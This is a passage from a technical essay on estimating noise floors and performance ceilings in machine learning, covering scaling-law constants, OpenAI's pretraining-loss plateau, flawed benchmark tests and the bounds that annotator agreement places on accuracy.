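In other datasets, the runs hardly constrain the constant. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions, into 210 categories. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, and the best fit put $E$ at the lowest value the search allowed, effectively zero. When they changed how the fit penalized errors, or refitted random 80% subsamples, $E$ ranged from 0 to about 0.2, but the quality of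 the fit barely changed. The upper end of that range is about a quarter of the lowest loss they measured (0.758).

Here the constant traded off against the data exponent, which was only 0.059. At that exponent, halving the data term would take more than 100,000 times as many jets, so across the runs the term fell only a small part of the way to zero.

Even so, Uslu and colleagues went on to train five larger models, using up to 113 times the largest compute budget in the fit, and the law predicted all five losses to within 0.7%. They also point out that the true noise floor must be above zero, since some jets of different kinds look alike. The law's prediction for infinite compute is therefore wrong.

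*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* tests the trade-off directly. Its fit to losses on image-and-text data has a common floor of 0.403 for models with and without a visual encoder. The researchers fixed the floor at values from 5% to 145% of 0.403 and refitted the other constants each time. Raising or lowering the floor by 10% increased the squared error of the fit by at most 27%, which is weak evidence against those values. With 12 data points and five constants, a standard F-test at the 95% level would reject a floor only if it increased the squared error by more than about 80% (assuming independent, normally distributed errors).

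The models without an encoder had the larger exponent at every floor tested, so their loss fell faster with compute. But the point at which they are predicted to catch up ranged from 4.8 to 9.0 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for floors within 10% of the fitted one. The exponents also depended heavily on the floor. For models with an encoder, the exponent was 0.30 at the fitted floor and 0.14 when the floor was close to zero.

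Leaving out the constant has a similar effect. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Omitting the constant nearly halved the fitted exponent and made the squared error almost ten times larger. The exponent falls because the local slope on a log–log plot is $\alpha(L-E)/L$, which is half the true exponent $\alpha$ when the constant $E$ makes up half of the loss $L$.

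So the Pythia data can clearly distinguish some constant from none. Distinguishing one plausible constant from another is much harder.

### Fitting loss, optimizer and starting point

Two teams that fit the same formula to the same runs can still report different constants if they search for the best fit in different ways.

The first choice is the fitting loss, which measures how far the formula's predictions are from the observed losses. Least squares penalizes the square of each prediction error, so a few badly predicted runs can dominate the fit. The usual alternative, the Huber loss, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Chinchilla-style fits apply it to the logarithm of the loss and switch to the linear part at prediction errors of about 0.1%, which limits the influence of outliers but doesn't eliminate it.

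The second choice is where to start the optimizer. The fitting loss has many local minima and flat valleys, so researchers run the optimizer from a grid of starting points and keep the best result. The original Chinchilla grid has 4,500 starting points, with starting values of $E$ between 0.37 and 2.72. This procedure doesn't show how close the result is to the best possible fit.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built an algorithm that finds a fit whose loss is guaranteed to be within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible in the region searched. It divides the space of possible constants into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the fitting loss in each. If a box's bound is higher than the lowest loss found so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats.

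They applied it to four published sets of training runs, including those for Chinchilla and Llama 3. A standard search from 3,125 starting points reached fitting losses 2% to 180% above the minimum. On the Llama 3 runs, a grid of only 32 starting points found a better fit than the search from 3,125.

They then looked for other constants that fitted each dataset at least as well as those found by the standard search. At 300 times the largest training compute, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from imperfect optimization. But in a synthetic example with a single scale variable, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimal fitting loss still differed by a factor of 75. The near-optimal fits form a long, curved region in which $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ change together, as in the three-run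 example.

These factors are compatible with forecasts that are accurate to within 1%, because loss changes so slowly with compute that a small disagreement about loss corresponds to a large disagreement about compute. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, lowering the 70-billion-parameter model's loss by 1% would take roughly twice the compute.

Researchers also choose which formula to fit. Barkeshli and colleagues compared the usual formula with two flexible regression methods, one of them a small neural network, on the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. Both methods had about half the formula's squared error on held-out runs within the measured range. Neither contains a constant that can be interpreted as a limit, so neither gives an estimate of $E$.

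### Nats per token and bits per byte

Comparing constants across studies requires a common unit. Language-model losses are usually in nats per token, but tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) differ. One that produces longer tokens leaves more to predict at each step, so its loss per token is higher even if the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing by the length of the text removes this effect:

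$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{nats per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}.$$

In plain English text, a byte is one character, and dividing nats by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ gives bits. On the web text used in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Pythia's tokenizer averages about 4.7 bytes per token, and the tokenizer of Delphi, another model family, averages about 4.9. Two models that predicted this text equally well would therefore differ by about 5% in nats per token if one used each tokenizer.

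At 4.7 bytes per token, Chinchilla's original constant is about 0.52 bits per byte and the refitted one about 0.56. Chinchilla used a different tokenizer and text, so these conversions are approximate.

### Estimating the entropy of text without a scaling law

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951. He showed a person part of a passage, had them guess the next letter until they got it right, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. Someone with exactly the same guessing habits could reconstruct the passage from those numbers alone. The numbers therefore contain all the information in the text, and their entropy is an upper bound on the entropy of the text.

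With 100 preceding letters visible, Shannon's upper bound was about 1.3 bits per character, for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. The lower bound was about 0.6, but it assumes that the person always guesses letters in order of their true probability. If the person doesn't, the lower bound can exceed the true entropy. For example, if the next letter is always certain but the person always guesses it second, the true entropy is zero, yet Shannon's lower-bound formula gives 2 bits.

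Shannon's figures also apply to a particular length of context. In 1990, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reexamined these results and suggested that the entropy of the next character keeps falling, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a context of $n$ characters. Going from 100 characters to 10,000 would then divide the entropy by ten, and it would approach zero as the context grew. A weaker version of the hypothesis adds a positive constant to the power law. Deciding between the two versions requires estimating a constant that trades off against an exponent, the same problem that arises with model size.

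Barkeshli and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that natural language has no known generating process from which to calculate its entropy. They use the smallest constant from their fits as a rough substitute. This was 5.40 nats per token for text generated from a table of word-pair frequencies and 3.18 for educational web text. A separate fit to two-layer transformers with a 100-token context, also trained on educational web text, gave 2.80. These values are useful for ranking sources by predictability, but the two estimates for educational web text differ by more than 10%.

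### Achieved losses bound the floor from above

A loss that some model has achieved is firmer evidence than an extrapolation, because the KL divergence is never negative and the noise floor therefore cannot be higher than that loss. In the ensemble study, with at most 512 bytes of context, the best achieved loss was 0.638 bits per byte. The true floor could lie anywhere below that, including below the extrapolated 0.593. Another strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, scored 0.682 under the same conditions, which is a valid but less useful upper bound. The choice between 0.593 and 0.638 as the floor has a modest effect on the study's results. The exponent for how fast its small models approach the floor is 0.187 with a floor of 0.593 and 0.199 with a floor of 0.638.

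A model's achieved loss can also show that a fitted constant is too high. Barkeshli and colleagues found a constant of 2.80 nats per token for two-layer transformers, which is about 0.86 bits per byte at 4.7 bytes per token. Kimi-K2-Base achieved 0.638 bits per byte with a context of similar length. The texts and tokenizers are not identical, but the gap is large enough that much of the 2.80 nats probably comes from the limits of two-layer transformers rather than from entropy.

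The same check narrows the ensemble study's other floor estimate, using a single dataset. For web text collected in August 2026, the researchers fitted one floor to 28 groups of models from five families. The best value was 0.317 nats per byte (0.458 bits), and floors from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted nearly as well by an F-test. A model had already achieved 0.334 on that text, which ruled out floors above that value, the top fifth of the range, but no measurement was available to rule out the lowest values.

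The loss is an upper bound on the noise floor only if it is measured on the same kind of text and with the same amount of context as the floor, and the text is new to the model. A model that has memorized a passage can score below the floor on it, which is why the researchers chose recent text.

A fit provides no comparable lower bound, because the lower end of its confidence interval is valid only if the formula is assumed. If the losses fall by nearly equal amounts with each tenfold increase in scale, ever lower constants, even negative ones, can fit the data with a smaller exponent. Zero is always a valid lower bound because the entropy of text cannot be negative, but a higher bound would require evidence that no predictor could do better, which losses from a finite set of models cannot provide. For the same reason, these losses cannot rule out Hilberg's hypothesis. On the August 2026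 text, models saw about 2,500 bytes of context on average, and extending Shannon's range to that length at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ would put the entropy between 0.12 and 0.26 bits per character. The best achieved loss, 0.48 bits per byte, is well above that range and therefore compatible with it.

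## What does a plateau in held-out error show?

Held-out error is the sum of the noise floor, the approximation gap and the training shortfall. A plateau across a series of models shows only that this sum stayed about the same while something else changed, so its meaning depends on what the developer was changing. A plateau can look like firmer evidence than a scaling-law constant because it requires no extrapolation, but it doesn't show that nothing will lower the error further.

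On some plateaus, error is still falling, but slowly. By the original Chinchilla constants, doubling the size of the 70-billion-parameter model lowers its predicted loss by 0.017 nats, and doubling its data lowers it by 0.029. Either change doubles the training compute but reduces the predicted loss by less than 2%. On a benchmark of 500 pass-or-fail problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so sampling error can easily hide small real gains.

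### Five causes and a check for each

If the curve really is flat, there are five common causes, and each has a check that can expose it.

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | Collect several labels per item, or give the model more context | Labels for the same input vary, and only extra context lowers the error |
| Limit of the class | Enlarge the model or change its architecture, with enough data to train it | Error falls, although more data and training did not help the old class |
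| Stalled recipe or budget | Change the optimizer or regularization, or train for longer, on the same data | Error falls with the same class and the same examples |
| Too little data | Add fresh examples from the same distribution | Held-out error falls and moves closer to training error |
| Faults in the test set | Relabel the items that strong models fail | Scores change without any retraining |

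A check that fails to lower the error is much weaker evidence than one that lowers it, because a plateau can have two causes at once. For example, a developer who tried only the standard recipe of Kim and colleagues would have concluded that capacity was not the problem, although larger models did help once weight decay was stronger.

This makes the noise floor the hardest diagnosis to support. Ten failed attempts to lower the error could mean that the error is at the noise floor, or that all ten missed the real bottleneck. The only positive evidence for a noise floor is variation in the labels, and measuring that requires labelling the same items more than once. It makes sense to start by relabelling a few dozen test items that the model got wrong, since this is usually the easiest check and needs no training run.

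### OpenAI's flat years

In November 2026, OpenAI published a loss curve with a plateau that later ended. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use log-perplexity (log loss in nats per token) to compare models and set shared safety standards. The figures are for base models, which have finished pretraining on text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

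*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports models' losses on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Later models went below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a loss of 0.76.

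The evaluation organization METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the release. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

Even a slope of 0.022 a year makes the early period look steadier than it was. Over the three and a quarter years from GPT-3.5's release to the breakpoint, that slope adds up to 0.07, which is less than the 0.08 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, so most of it seems to come from the first step. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

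From this curve, someone at the end of 2025 could reasonably have estimated the noise floor for this code at around 0.9. Later models scored below 0.8 on the same test, so the floor was at least 0.1 lower than that.

Enlarging the model had already lowered the loss in the middle of the flat period. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came after the loss had started to fall again.

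The chart plots loss against date, but a developer may not scale up pretraining every year. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI's base models used similar amounts of compute from 2023 to 2025, a flat line over time would be compatible with a normal scaling law, because under such a law similar compute gives similar loss.

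It is harder to tell which term of the identity fell in 2026, because OpenAI does not publish the sizes or training data of these models. Larger networks would have reduced the approximation gap, and more data or a better training recipe would have reduced the training shortfall. The lower losses rule out a noise floor at 0.9, but they don't show whether 0.9 was close to the best-in-class risk for models of GPT-4's size.

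### Why did the loss start falling again?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining stalled and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes this as the null hypothesis for other explanations to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model code-named Spud then appeared around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed about five or six months later. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time to apply the accumulated research and use computing power that was already available.

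If that is right, the average over the whole period is more informative than either slope. The loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026, or about 0.04 a year. That is twice METR's slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one.

The alternative is a lasting increase in the pace of research. Both explanations predict a steep fall in 2026, but catch-up should slow once the backlog is used up, so the next few models will be better evidence than the existing 13. The size of the break is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend.

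Changes in how OpenAI measured the loss could also have affected the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has about twice as many entries. A larger vocabulary tends to produce longer tokens, and so a higher loss per token. If tokens became 5% longer on this code and nobody corrected for it, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase would cancel out about two years of progress at 0.022 a year. So a tokenizer change could have made progress during the flat period look slower than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI later switched to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

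Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as possible but doubtful, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. A small test set is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring their absolute loss, because an unusually difficult passage raises every model's loss. But a small set of one company's code might exaggerate the benefit of a change that mostly helps with that kind of code. Raschka mentions that labs still tune the share of code in the training data, and a larger share would lower this loss without necessarily improving predictions of other text. Scoring the same 13 models on web text would test for that.

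Stalled scaling followed by catch-up probably accounts for much of the break, but there is some evidence from Anthropic that other factors contributed.

### An unknown floor and losses from different labs

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of the metric that Pachocki acknowledges: the difficulty of comparing labs, detachment from evaluations that developers can act on, advances outside pretraining, and an unknown floor.

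It is hard to judge how much progress a drop in loss represents when the noise floor is unknown. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the removable loss. If the floor is 0.7, the same fall removed 71%. We can't distinguish these cases from the losses alone, for the same reasons that the constant in a scaling law is hard to estimate. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, which implies that he believes the floor is lower than that, but this is a forecast, not a measurement.

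Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR reads the new curve as showing that Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

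The shapes of the curves are still useful. If transformers in general had reached a limit on predicting text in 2023, both curves would probably have flattened. Only OpenAI's did, so the cause was more likely in its own training runs. The faster fall at both companies in 2026 is weak evidence of a cause beyond OpenAI catching up. Both companies may simply have bought more computing power.

A proper comparison would require every lab to score its models on the same unseen text and report bits per byte. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce a shared dataset fairly easily. They worry more about gaming. For example, a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite on any text that includes the letter. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones might also raise a model's loss without making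 it much less capable.

Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so progress can continue in that stage while the loss stays flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that relies on extended reasoning. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

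In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates the size of this effect for reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same base-model loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of these open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The estimate was similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. It may not apply to closed models like OpenAI's.

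A break in OpenAI's loss shows the opposite mismatch, since METR found no matching break in either the Epoch index or its own capability index. Three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, and that the balance between this skill and base-model prediction has varied over time in OpenAI's models. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

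If labs adopted limits on loss, those limits could also cause plateaus. Pachocki proposes that developers commit to not crossing agreed limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches some milestone. The loss of released models could then stay flat for a year while labs improved reinforcement learning and looked for better training methods. Lorica reports that Anthropic raises both kinds of work as problems with the proposal.

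### When the test is at fault

A benchmark score can also level off because the tests reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, the model writes a change to the code, and the score is the share of changes that pass a set of tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

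OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked for features not described in the issue.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who fixed every issue correctly but never guessed what a flawed test required would score about 84%. The plateau at 81% was close to this figure, so it was poor evidence of a limit on the models' programming ability.

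A score above 84% wouldn't necessarily reflect greater ability, either. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. Because flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, the net effect is hard to work out from the score.

Where such errors belong in the identity depends on whether a model could predict them from the input. Suppose that a test expects a function with a particular name and the issue does not give the name. If several names are reasonable and nothing in the input shows which one the test will accept, the resulting error is part of the noise floor for that input. Adding a sentence to the issue that gives the name would remove it. If the test is instead wrong in a way that a model could learn to predict, the noise floor is zero and the best-scoring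 model reproduces the mistake. The error is then a mismatch between the test and the intended target, which is working code.

Something similar happened with the ImageNet benchmark several years earlier. Each of the 50,000 photographs in its validation set has one label from 1,000 categories, although many show several objects. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) used the predictions of a range of models to propose candidate labels for each image, and had people judge which applied. The gains of recent models were substantially smaller under the new labels than under the old ones. The original labels matched the new ones on only about 90% of images, and the best models' predictions matched the new labels more often than that.

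Part of the apparent progress therefore came from learning the quirks of the original labels, so flaws in a test set can hide a plateau as well as cause one.

Relabelling also helps show how much of the remaining error is real. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every answer marked wrong for a few top ImageNet models. Nearly half of these answers were correct, but the reviewers found around 40% obviously wrong. The models still had room to improve, though less than their scores suggested.

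Reviewing only the items a model failed biases the corrected score upward. Reviewers can find correct answers that the test rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted, so their corrections can only raise the score. An unbiased estimate also requires reviewing a random sample of the items the model passed.

### A ceiling at 90% for robust image classifiers

The noise floor changes with the loss as well as with the labels, and adversarial robustness gives a clear example. An adversarial attack alters an image slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers measure robustness by letting an attacker make the worst alteration within some limit:

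$$R_{\text{adv}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its original label, $\delta$ the alteration and $\ell$ the loss. The condition under the maximum means no colour value can change by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the usual limit is 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

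On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the best classifiers are close to 100% accurate, so there can't be much label noise. Robust accuracy, which is accuracy on images altered to fool the classifier, is far lower. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted scaling laws that relate robust accuracy to model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic training images. Their best model scored 74% against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, three percentage points above the previous record. From the fitted laws, they predicted that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off near 90%.

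The researchers then ran a small study to compare this ceiling with human performance. They showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. They attribute this to attacks that change what an image appears to show. These images keep their original labels, so a person who correctly describes what one now shows is marked wrong.

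The model misclassifies 26% of the images, and people, who score 90%, misclassify about 10%. If people are right on every image the model classifies correctly, they also fail on roughly four in ten of the images it gets wrong. As with SWE-bench, some of the apparent error comes from the test.

This is better evidence than a fitted ceiling alone, but the two 90% figures measure different things. The predicted ceiling is for models tested on images designed to fool them, whereas the people saw images designed to fool a neural network. An attacker who could target human vision directly would presumably push people's score lower, so the agreement between the figures may be partly a coincidence.

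Progress since then has been too small to test the prediction. Later in 2024, a method called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal activations, raised the same model's score from 73.71% to 75.28%, still far below 90%.

There is also a reason to doubt that 90% is the noise floor for this loss. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between CIFAR-10 images with different labels. Even the closest pair in the training set differed by about 0.21 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can move each image by only 0.031, so the altered versions of two such images never overlap. A predictor that gave every altered version its original label would therefore have perfect robust accuracy on those images. (Fresh images might lie closer together, so this does not prove that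 the noise floor is zero.)

Such a predictor would have to keep answering "cat" for an altered image that people now see as a frog. It would have a lower measured error than a person even though it described the picture less accurately.

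## Does agreement between annotators cap a model's accuracy?

Pairwise agreement is the probability that two annotators give the same item the same label. Suppose two moderators agree on 68% of messages, and a classifier also agrees with a moderator on 68%. The classifier may still have room to improve, because a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

A model can match an annotator's label more often than two annotators match each other. Suppose each annotator independently has a probability $p$ of marking a given message as a violation. Two annotators agree if both mark it or neither does, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A model that always gives the more common label matches a new annotator with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. At $p = 0.8$, two annotators agree 68% of the time, and the model matches a new annotator 80% of the time.

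Two annotators can disagree because either of them gave the unusual answer, but the model never gives it, so only the annotator can cause a mismatch. The claim that agreement caps accuracy does hold for a model that imitates the annotators' noise. If it answered "violation" at random 80% of the time, it would behave like one more annotator and score 68%.

The score also depends on the kind of label in the test set. If the test label is the majority vote of five annotators, the model that always answers "violation" is right about 94% of the time, because at least three of the five usually choose that label. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) therefore defines separate ceilings for a random annotator's label, a majority vote and a soft label (the share of annotators who chose each label).

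A model can look superhuman when its agreement with the average human rating is compared with the agreement between individual people. On *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of judging scientific figures, an AI agent's ratings came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while pairs of people came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper warns that these are different quantities. A person's rating would also be closer to an average than to another individual's rating.

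### The range of ceilings that fits one agreement figure

Real datasets mix clear and ambiguous items, and pairwise agreement averages over both. That average still limits the accuracy ceiling, the highest expected accuracy any predictor could reach against a specified kind of label. The derivation below uses a single new annotator's label, so the ceiling is 1 minus the noise floor under 0-1 loss.

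It needs annotators who are exchangeable, meaning that any of them might have labelled any item, and whose labels are independent once the item is fixed. The model must also see the same item as they do. For a two-way label, let $d(x)$ be the lead of the more common label on item $x$, so that $d$ is 0 for an even split, 0.6 for an 80–20 split and 1 for a unanimous item. The more common label has probability $(1+d)/2$, and squaring and adding the two probabilities gives $(1+d^2)/2$. Averaged over items, the pairwise agreement $a$ and the ceiling $C$ are

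$$a = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d]}{2}.$$

Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, and so $C$ is at least $a$. In the other direction, the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[d^2]} = \sqrt{2a-1}$. Therefore

$$a \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

When two annotators agree on 68% of binary labels, the ceiling on a model's accuracy can be as low as 68% or as high as 80%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across items. If every item splits 80–20, agreement is 68% and the ceiling is 80%. If annotators are unanimous on 36% of items and split evenly on the rest, agreement is still $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$, but the ceiling is also 68%.

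| Pairwise agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 97% |

When each test label comes from one annotator, the range is widest at 62.5% agreement, where it spans 12.5 percentage points. It can be much wider if the test labels are majority votes. With 68% agreement, the ceiling against a majority of five is 94% if every item splits 80–20. In the dataset of unanimous items and coin flips, the ceiling stays at 68%, because a majority vote among five coin flips is also a coin flip. A developer needs several labels per item to see how agreement varies between items and tell such cases apart.

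Agreement between annotators is a lower bound on the highest accuracy any predictor can reach, which is nearly the opposite of the usual claim that agreement caps accuracy. It is therefore useful for showing that a model has room to improve. If annotators agree 80% of the time and the model matches a fresh annotator 72% of the time, some predictor would score at least 8 points higher, though it might lie outside the model's class. If the model instead scores 85%, the remaining room is between 0 and about 4 points.

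With more than two labels, the ceiling on accuracy lies between $a$ and $\sqrt{a}$. An item's agreement is the sum of its squared label probabilities, which lies between the square of the highest probability and the highest probability itself.

Statisticians know the two-label inequality from the study of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each new item the label of the most similar training example. With unlimited data, that example is almost identical to the item, so copying its label is like asking a second annotator, and the classifier's error approaches the annotators' disagreement rate. Cover and Hart proved in the 1960s that this error is at most $2R^*(1-R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the noise floor. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives a short proof that works for every distribution of the data. Solving for $R^*$ gives the upper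 end of the range above. As a rule of thumb, the noise floor lies between half the disagreement rate and all of it.

### Kappa, alpha and correlation

Two annotators who label at random still agree some of the time, so most papers report a measure that corrects for chance. The most common is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups by averaging agreement over pairs of annotators and calculating chance agreement from the pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows missing labels and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1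 against a 5.

The choice of agreement statistic hardly matters on simple data. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.737 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.734 for the same two annotators. It interprets both using the Landis–Koch scale, a 1977 convention in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

None of these coefficients is a ceiling on accuracy, because they are on a different scale. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge gave the same label 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. That kappa doesn't mean accuracy is limited to 71%.

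Tasks with the same accuracy ceiling can also have very different kappas. If every message splits annotators 80–20, the ceiling is 80% and two annotators agree 68% of the time. When half the messages lean towards "violation" and half towards "fine", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.36. When they all lean towards "violation", chance agreement is also 68%, so kappa is zero. Knowing which message an annotator is labelling then doesn't help predict the label, but a model that always answers "violation" still scores 80%.

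Rare labels have a similar effect. Suppose two annotators each flag 50 of 1,000 messages and agree on only 25 of those. They agree on 95% of all messages, and the accuracy ceiling is at least 95%, but kappa is about 0.47, which counts as only "moderate" agreement. The high ceiling is not very reassuring, because a model that never flags anything also scores 95%. When violations are this rare, developers need to examine errors on flagged messages separately.

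*Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) adds that kappa becomes very sensitive to the estimate of chance agreement once that estimate passes about 0.5, and that papers rarely explain how they calculated it.

The annotators' kappa is not an upper limit on a model's kappa, even though both are on the same scale. When the two labels are equally common, kappa equals $2a - 1$, and the range derived above implies that the best possible kappa between a model and an annotator lies between $\kappa$ and $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the annotators' kappa. If the annotators' kappa is 0.36, the model's limit could be as high as 0.6.

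The square root also appears when annotators give numerical scores. The reliability of an average rating is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between items, and it equals the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels. A perfect model has no rater noise, so its correlation with one panel's average can reach the square root of the reliability. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses a reliability coefficient as the upper bound for an ideal model. By this argument, that bound is too low, for the same reason that pairwise agreement is too low a bound on accuracy.

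Different estimates of the "human ceiling" can be far apart. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of spoken fluency, pairs of trained raters had an average correlation of 0.39, and one rater's correlation with the consensus of 80 raters was about 0.62. The reliability of that consensus was 0.979, so a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it. A model with a correlation of 0.7 would beat a typical rater but fall well short of that limit.

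The limit is lower with fewer raters. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which predicts how safe a place looks to people, estimates a limit of 0.737 with about seven ratings per image. Its model reached 0.26, so rater noise explains only part of the shortfall.

### Systems that beat agreement

Boguslav and Cohen searched for the origin of the ceiling claim in natural language processing research. They quote six papers that state it, some by leading researchers, but none cites a source. Neither they nor a professional literature search service could find one. Two of the statements make the weaker claim that agreement limits how well researchers can measure performance. This claim is more defensible, since noisy test labels make it harder to tell two good systems apart.

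The search also found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. They included programs for finding medical terms in clinical notes and for detecting lies in trial testimony. The median score of the 20 systems was 0.836, and the median agreement was 0.75.

These counterexamples are weaker evidence than they appear. Nearly all the papers score the system with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system finds. Some measure agreement between annotators with kappa. The two scales coincide only when chance agreement is close to zero, as when people mark names in a long document. Otherwise kappa is lower than raw agreement, so an F1 above kappa does little to show that the system exceeded the annotators' agreement. The 20 systems also came from a search for exceptions, so they don't show how common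 exceptions are.

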